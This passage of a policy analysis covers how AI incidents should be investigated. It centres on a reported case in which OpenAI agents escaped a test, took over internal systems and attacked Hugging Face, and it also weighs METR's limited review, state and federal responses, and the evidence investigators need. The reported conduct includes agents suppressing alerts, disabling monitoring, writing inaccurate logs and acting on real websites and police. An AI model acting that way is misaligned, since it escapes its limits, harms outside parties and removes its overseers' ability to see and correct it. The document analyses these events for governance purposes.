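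METR had reported OpenAI's explanation that the period began on 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the internal service, and ended on 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack alone, but much less so for finding out why OpenAI lost control of its agents, because that loss of control had begun weeks earlier.

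METR did not present its work as a full investigation. It thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", but it also listed what it had been unable to examine. Casar's criticisms of the scope rely heavily on that list. OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could describe the terms, which may have been OpenAI's most useful concession. Without that description, readers could easily have mistaken the report for a broader endorsement of OpenAI's conduct.

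A commenter on the LessWrong forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI rather than METR for the restrictions. The commenter wanted companies to offer "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", or legislators to require it after serious enough incidents. Arguments for a public body like the NTSB have since entered the debate in Congress.

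METR had called for more the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in depth. In May it had documented 44 cases, across several companies, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The first column below follows The Decoder's summary of the proposal, and the second METR's report.

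| What METR thought investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
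| A judgement on whether the planned repairs address the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI fits the description of this narrower first stage. Nobody has announced an independent second stage to cover the model's training.

### What OpenAI changed

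OpenAI started making changes before any authority ordered it to, as Uber had done after Tempe. It paused one type of training, reinforcement learning, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also announced these measures:

- chain-of-thought monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools
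- stronger isolation of test environments, and tighter limits on internet access
- clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it
- a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false

The last two address the mistake of 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the test and let the test run. If tests are paused by default, a dangerous one is less likely to continue because of one person's guess.

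It is difficult to tell how much of this OpenAI had finished. Its technical report lists measures under "Changes made" but describes some of them as still under development, including the tools for stopping tests across the company. The NTSB would probably have graded many of these measures "Open, Acceptable Response" and asked for an update. METR had no mandate to follow up, and outsiders have no public list of recommendations to check OpenAI's progress against.

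Monitoring also depends on the models continuing to reason in a form that people or other models can read. On 3 September, eight days after publishing its report, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Blumenthal, who asked why OpenAI had released the model anyway, the company disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). This suggests that the repairs announced in August had not solved the problem.

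### Letters to Washington

The federal government's first public response was cautious. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quoted an official who said President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. Members of Congress had already begun proposing bills.

On 30 July, fifteen people, most of them from AI policy and advocacy groups, asked Trump to open an investigation with the help of independent auditors. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they praised OpenAI for reporting the incident "diligently". They wanted the government to determine how the breach had happened, whether safeguards and reporting had been adequate, and what would prevent another. METR's agreement excluded similar questions. The administration does not appear to have announced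 such an investigation.

A day later, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) made a similar request to Congress. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In a letter dated the same day, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) told OpenAI that it had run the model "without reasonable controls or oversight".

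In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee he chairs. He wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", and he asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had already conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report.

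These letters put political pressure on OpenAI but did not oblige it to answer fully. In his first letter, Casar asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing. OpenAI acknowledged in its reply that there was earlier activity in May and June, but did not say how many times this had happened.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand answers from OpenAI. He announced an investigation in September, served the company with a subpoena on the 30th, and sued it in a San Francisco court on 16 November. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27.

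This number is the clearest sign of what METR's terms had left out. Casar and Blumenthal had both asked for lists or counts of such incidents, and METR had agreed not to examine whether there was a wider pattern. The number calls for some caution, because it comes from one side of a lawsuit and "lost control" could mean anything from a trivial breach of the rules to another incident like the Hugging Face one. OpenAI might also have volunteered it without being compelled. Even so, a state investigator with a subpoena seems to have learned in about seven weeks what Congress had failed to obtain by letter.

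Bonta alleged that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct was a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He asked for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law, the surrender of any resulting profits, and court orders to stop the practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders would probably matter more than the penalties, because a judge could turn some of its voluntary safeguards into legal duties.

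Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR). The missed warnings in OpenAI's own report partly support him. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. His first point may well be true, but it is a weak defence if OpenAI ignored warnings about its own agents.

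California's complaint uses the figure of about 700 attacking agents, which METR could establish because OpenAI had shared its records. A rule keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits, but no equivalent protects a company that invites METR to investigate, and METR had worried about discouraging such invitations. The next company to lose control of its agents may decide to publish less. But OpenAI had published a great deal and still, if the complaint is right, did not disclose about two-thirds of its incidents.

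### The European Commission

The European Union already has a regulator with powers over companies like OpenAI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked outside systems, how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

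The Commission could in principle examine the safeguards and repairs that METR could not. But the law exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests like those OpenAI was running in July. If they are right, the Commission's powers would begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and these agents ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

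## Proposals for a body to investigate AI incidents

Researchers proposed a public body to investigate AI incidents well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied how healthcare, transport and cybersecurity learn from their failures. It recommended an independent agency that would find the root cause of any significant AI incident and make safety recommendations. The NTSB does roughly the same for transport. CSET's summary of the idea does not explain how the agency would get evidence from an unwilling company, or whether anyone would have to respond to its recommendations.

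CSET gave more attention to reporting, because an investigator must first hear about an incident. It found two organisations actively collecting AI incidents, and both depended on reports from the public. In healthcare, it found that voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It therefore recommended that the law require companies to report some incidents, with extra channels for voluntary reports and for the public. The public channel may be important, since Ford learned of its fatal San Antonio crash from a post on an owners' forum.

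### From advice to orders

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a much stronger agency. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person does so with the model's help, the company would have to report an incident, even if nobody was harmed.

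The company would have 24 hours to notify the agency, which could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could then demand documents and access to the model to work out the cause. Finally, it could order every relevant company to improve its security, including those that had not had an incident.

Ortega's definition usefully settles in advance what counts as an incident. But a company that writes its own case can claim less and so have less to report, much as carmakers under recommendation H-17-41 could choose loose limits for their own systems. The regime also covers only publicly released models, although Ortega notes that it could in principle extend to internal use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so the incident would largely have fallen outside the regime.

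A framework for Utah relies on consent instead. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, Michelle Sipics wrote it at the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, for the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office exempts some companies from state rules while they try out AI products under its supervision. If one of these products caused harm, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together to prevent a repeat rather than to punish anyone. Companies would sign a pledge to publish the findings. Utah could presumably refuse an exemption to a company that would not sign, but this gives it leverage only over companies that want an exemption.

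In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed the body most like the NTSB. They wrote in the Guardian that no government agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which quotes their article, they want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR.

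The proposal also includes limits to protect companies. The body would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, and would have to confine the investigation to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

These limits would make the proposal easier for AI companies to accept, but they could have serious drawbacks. METR's agreement with OpenAI also confined it to a single incident. California reportedly learned through a subpoena how many other times OpenAI had lost control of agents. A federal body restricted to one incident might not have asked about the others, and if its priority had kept the states out, California could not have asked either. The NTSB's priority is less restrictive, since NHTSA can still run its own inquiry into the same crash.

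### The bills in Congress

Members of the House of Representatives have introduced three bills that deal with AI incidents, none of which would create a separate investigating body:

- The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require incident reports and outside assessments of the largest AI developers, and would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives its referral to two committees that day as the latest action.
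- The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is mainly about reports to the Secretary of Commerce. It went to committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).
- The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make companies maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July.

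None of the three appears to have passed the House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Lieu argued in an interview that continuing attacks by AI agents made his bill more urgent (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). All three bills face the same January deadline as the two that would replace the Cyber Safety Review Board, and those two come closer to creating an AI investigator.

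The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The board's duties would be to develop tests of dangerous capabilities and write best practices, not to investigate incidents. Companies could choose whether to share information about incidents.

The table compares the four proposals and three House bills with the EU's AI Act, which is already in force. "Not specified" means the bill, or the published summary of the proposal, does not mention the power.

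| Proposal or law | Hearing of incidents | Obtaining evidence | Publishing | Requiring an answer | Requiring a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Compulsory, voluntary and public reports | Not specified | Would educate the public, but no details | Not specified | No, recommendations only |
| Ortega | Within 24 hours | Access to the model and documents | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, at all relevant companies |
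| Aspen framework for Utah | Not specified | Joint investigation with the developer | Companies pledge to publish findings | Not specified | Not specified |
| Arnold and Llerena | Not specified | Compulsory documents, testimony and examination of systems | Implied by the comparison with the NTSB | Not specified | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Within 72 hours | Outside assessors get records, staff and systems | Companies publish redacted assessments | Within 14 days, to the assessor | In an emergency; otherwise left to regulations |
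| AI Incident Reporting Act | Within 7 days | Subpoena, to check compliance with the act | Reports stay confidential, but congressional leaders are told | Follow-up reports as facts emerge | Only to correct breaches of the act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Within 15 days | Subpoena, investigation and inspection | Report to Congress on each emergency order | Confirmation that an order has been carried out | Yes, after a serious enough incident |
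| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Documents and access to the model | No duty to publish an account of an incident | Yes, to requests for information | Yes, including withdrawal from sale |

### Reports that nobody has to investigate

The reporting deadlines differ enough to matter. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If this gave OpenAI reason to believe that it had lost control of a model, it would have had to report by 8 July under the FRONTIER Act, by 12 July under Moran's reporting bill and by 20 July under the Kill Switch Act. The last significant attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline might therefore have alerted the government in time to help, but only if somebody there had read the report and acted on it.

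The FRONTIER Act would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to review every incident report from a company. It would not give that official subpoena power to investigate the cause of an incident. The reports would be confidential, and the public would mostly learn of incidents from anonymised totals in a yearly report to Congress, starting in 2028.

Private assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would probably do any real investigation. The largest developers would have to hire one, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge at least every six months whether their safeguards were good enough. After a serious incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. Unlike METR at OpenAI, the assessor would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a company that refused could be fined up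 to $1 million a day.

The assessor would judge whether the safeguards were adequate. It would often have to work out why an incident happened to do this, but the bill does not require it to publish a cause. The company would choose and pay the assessor. The bill requires rules against conflicts of interest, and Congress's auditors would report each year on how independent the assessors were. An assessor that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to go easy on its client that an NTSB investigator does not have.

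The most useful part of the bill is how it handles recommendations. Within 14 days of receiving an assessment, the company must describe in writing what it has done or will do about each recommended correction. The assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. This resembles the NTSB's system of replies and grades but adds a fine for not replying. Under such a rule, Tesla would have had to respond in writing to recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42, which it never answered.

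A company could still reply that it intended to do nothing. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write regulations on when corrections are compulsory, so the department might acquire a power to order repairs. But the only such power the bill itself spells out is for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents accessed five customer datasets, would probably not have met that test. For cases that fall short of it, the bill itself sets out no power like NHTSA's to order a recall.

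Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act addresses a different problem, that companies may be afraid to report. It would bar anyone from using a company's report as evidence against it in a lawsuit, prosecution or administrative case, and bar any government from using the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. The NTSB's protection is much narrower, because it keeps only the board's own analysis out of damages suits, and the facts become public.

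Moran's rule would make reporting safer for companies but less useful. NHTSA opened its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility because of compulsory crash reports, and this bill appears to forbid an AI regulator from doing the same. Agencies could still use a report to prevent a risk to public safety, and a company would still be liable for anything that others could prove from independent evidence. The public safety exception could be broad enough to undo much of the ban, and a court would probably have to decide how broad it is.

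The bill does cover near misses that the other two might not. A company would have to report an incident if serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it. This is valuable because the next such incident may cause harm, and nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about the near miss.

The AI Kill Switch Act would grant the strongest investigative powers of the three. The Department of Homeland Security could subpoena testimony and documents, conduct investigations, and inspect a company's premises to check that it had obeyed an order. The department would use these powers through the director of CISA, an agency that had no permanent leader when Moran and Lieu introduced the bill. After giving an order, the department would have to tell Congress which company received it, what it required, and why the department had decided that an incident had occurred, but it would not have to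 find out what caused the incident.

The bill might not have covered OpenAI's agents, although news coverage linked the two. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment, but a company would have good grounds to disagree. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the sponsors may not have had this kind of incident in mind.

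The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to report incidents or submit to audits, while leaving general laws in place. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. A state probably could not set up its own AI investigator and require developers to report to it.

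### What the European Commission can already do

The European Commission can both investigate and enforce, as Ortega wanted a single agency to do. Under the AI Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can tell a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company that refuses.

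The Commission can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. This could be useful for the changes OpenAI announced in August, which nobody outside the company is responsible for checking.

But the Commission has some weaknesses as an investigator of incidents. Its powers are for checking compliance and assessing risks within the EU, and it has no duty to explain to the public why an incident happened. It might also be reluctant to draw attention to a case in which it had accepted weak safeguards. And the law's research exemption may prevent it from investigating the kind of test in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

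### The case for keeping investigators separate

People who want an AI investigator with no power to punish usually argue first that an engineer who knows why a safeguard failed may speak more freely to someone who cannot fine her employer. But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explained that a candid report shows what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, so it is useful both for preventing the next incident and for suing or prosecuting the company. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, draws on what METR found in records that OpenAI had shared.

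But a separate agency does not solve this problem by itself. Lawyers can use the facts in an NTSB docket whichever agency collected them. Protecting witnesses requires a rule about how others may use the evidence, and Congress could attach one to any agency, as Moran's bill would. Candour also matters less when the main evidence is a log that the company had to keep than when investigators are examining human decisions, such as OpenAI's decision in June to let the test run.

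Independence is a better reason for separation. An agency that licenses assessors or tests models before release may share the blame when a model goes wrong. Suppose a licensed assessor approved a company's safeguards a month before the company's agents escaped. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive the incident report, and part of the explanation might be that the department should never have licensed the assessor. The NTSB could put the FAA first in its probable cause for the collision over the Potomac because the NTSB is outside the FAA's department and had approved nothing itself.

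The United States hardly has an AI regulator to criticise, so this independence would solve a problem that does not exist yet, but it is easier to set up an independent body at the start than to separate one later. Congress took seven years to move the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which never left its department, lost all its members through a single memo. Inspectors general and congressional auditors can also investigate a regulator's mistakes, but they rarely have the technical staff to reconstruct what an AI agent did.

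### The case for binding powers

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's duties on outside assessment would apply only to developers that, in the past three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. If one of these companies ignored a recommendation, a large share of the world's most capable systems would remain unrepaired. This is an argument for letting investigators order a company to fix a dangerous fault they have found.

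An order needs a firmer basis than advice because the agency may have to defend it in court. An investigator that gave orders would have to build a legal case while it investigated, and witnesses would be more guarded as a result. This problem would be especially serious for Ortega's agency, since its orders would bind companies whose systems it had not examined. Publicity should also work better in a small industry, because a list showing what each of five companies had done about a recommendation is short enough for customers and legislators to read.

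Ortega justifies his proposal by comparing it with existing arrangements for nuclear power, biological research and aviation. The comparison with aviation only partly supports it, because the NTSB investigates crashes and the FAA makes any new rules, whereas his agency would do both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer precedent because it both regulates reactors and runs the system for handling incidents at them.

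The speed of AI development is another argument for binding powers. The NTSB allows recipients 90 days to reply to a recommendation, and an AI company might replace the model concerned before it declines. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after METR published its report.

Yet orders can also go out of date, and a company may keep obeying one that no longer helps because breaking it would be illegal. Investigators can also act quickly without binding powers, as the NTSB did with its urgent recommendation about the Washington helicopter route. But that recommendation went to the FAA, a regulator with full control over the airspace, and AI has no equivalent regulator in the United States.

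The hardest objection to answer is that the United States has no AI regulator comparable to the FAA or NHTSA, whose existence lets the NTSB leave enforcement to others. An American AI investigator would address its recommendations mainly to the companies themselves and to agencies whose advice is mostly voluntary. Hoefer reported that in October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, three federal agencies published guidance on the subject that listed notifying the government as one of ten voluntary practices.

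Congress could create a regulator as well as an investigator, but NHTSA's long refusal to act on Autopilot shows that a regulator may not follow an investigator's recommendations. If Congress gave the investigator binding powers only because no other agency had them, those powers would be hard to take away later. A better arrangement would let the investigator compel evidence and require any company to reply publicly within a few weeks, and would give a different agency the power to order changes. The drawback is that Congress would have to create two new bodies, and it has so far created neither.

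### What evidence an investigator would need

Investigators can re-examine a wrecked car, but an AI agent leaves only the records someone arranged to keep, and its developer may change or retire the model soon afterwards. To explain an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an investigator would want at least the following.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: instructions, outputs and written reasoning, with times | What the agent did, in what order and apparently why | Whoever runs the agent, and often the developer |
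| Tool records: commands, web requests, files and messages | Whether the agent's own account is true | Whoever runs the agent, and the owners of the systems it used |
| System documentation: permissions, safeguards and the design of any test | What the agent was supposed to be able to do | The developer and whoever set up the agent |
| The exact version of the model | Whether the behaviour happens again | The developer |
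| Training records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | The developer |
| Alerts and staff messages | What people knew and when | The company running the agent |

Tool records are important because an agent's own log may be wrong, as some of the transcripts from OpenAI were. An investigator can check the transcripts against records from outside the company, such as Hugging Face's.

The October guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), partly addresses these issues. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance recommends that companies collect, keep and analyse evidence, and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. According to Hoefer, it also recommends tamper-resistant logs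 and a root-cause analysis. Ordinary logs might not be enough, because an agent that controls a computer may be able to edit the records on it, and OpenAI's agents took over parts of the company's research systems.

The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. An incident can meet this definition even if nobody outside the company is harmed. This is a sensible trigger for keeping evidence, because the company may not know at first whether the agent has affected anybody else.

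Two of Anthropic's cases, both described by Hoefer, show why several organisations may have to keep records, and for how long. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic's logs might explain why the model turned to the real site, but the department's records are the best check on what the model submitted.

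In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. If Anthropic had been deleting its logs after 30 days, the evidence of why the model sent the tip would have been gone before anyone knew about the incident. Reporting deadlines would not prevent this, because they start only when a company discovers the incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted cloud companies to keep access logs for at least six months, and a similar period for AI agents would have been more than long enough in this case.

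The developer has nearly all the evidence when an incident happens during a test, but in everyday use the evidence may be spread across several companies. Suppose a bank uses an agent built on another company's model, and the agent sends money to the wrong people. The bank knows what it allowed the agent to do, the developer may have the model's outputs, and the payment company has a record of the transfers. If the bank runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers, the developer may have no record at all.

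A law that covered only developers would therefore miss much of the evidence, yet the American bills concentrate on developers. The FRONTIER Act and Moran's reporting bill apply to companies that develop advanced models, and Moran's also applies to companies that substantially modify them. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A bank that only used an agent would not have to keep any evidence under these bills. The October guidance is mainly for companies that train or test agents, though the agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy them.

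Officials have not settled who should keep which records. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a federal meeting on AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as needing further work. The most practical rule would probably require whoever runs an agent to keep its logs and tool records, and require the developer to supply a model that can produce them. Otherwise the operator could depend on the developer for evidence, much as Ford's investigators needed a supplier's special tool to read part of the car's data.

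Such a rule would have drawbacks, because complete logs contain customers' private messages and companies' secrets, and a store of them would attract thieves. A law could limit the duty to agents that use tools for long periods with little supervision, which are the main subject of the October guidance. It could also leave the logs with the company unless an investigator asked for them.

The model itself needs protection too. Lieu's office presented the Kill Switch Act as a way to preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures". A company under an emergency order would have to keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and data on how it had been running. But the duty would begin only with the order, and the logs could be gone by then, because a company has up to 15 days to report an incident before the department considers an order.

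Investigators also need to be able to use the preserved weights. METR could not run the main model behind the July attack. The NTSB has a right to whatever it needs to interpret a car's recording. The equivalent for an AI investigator would be the right to run the same model in a copy of the same environment and see whether it did the same thing again.
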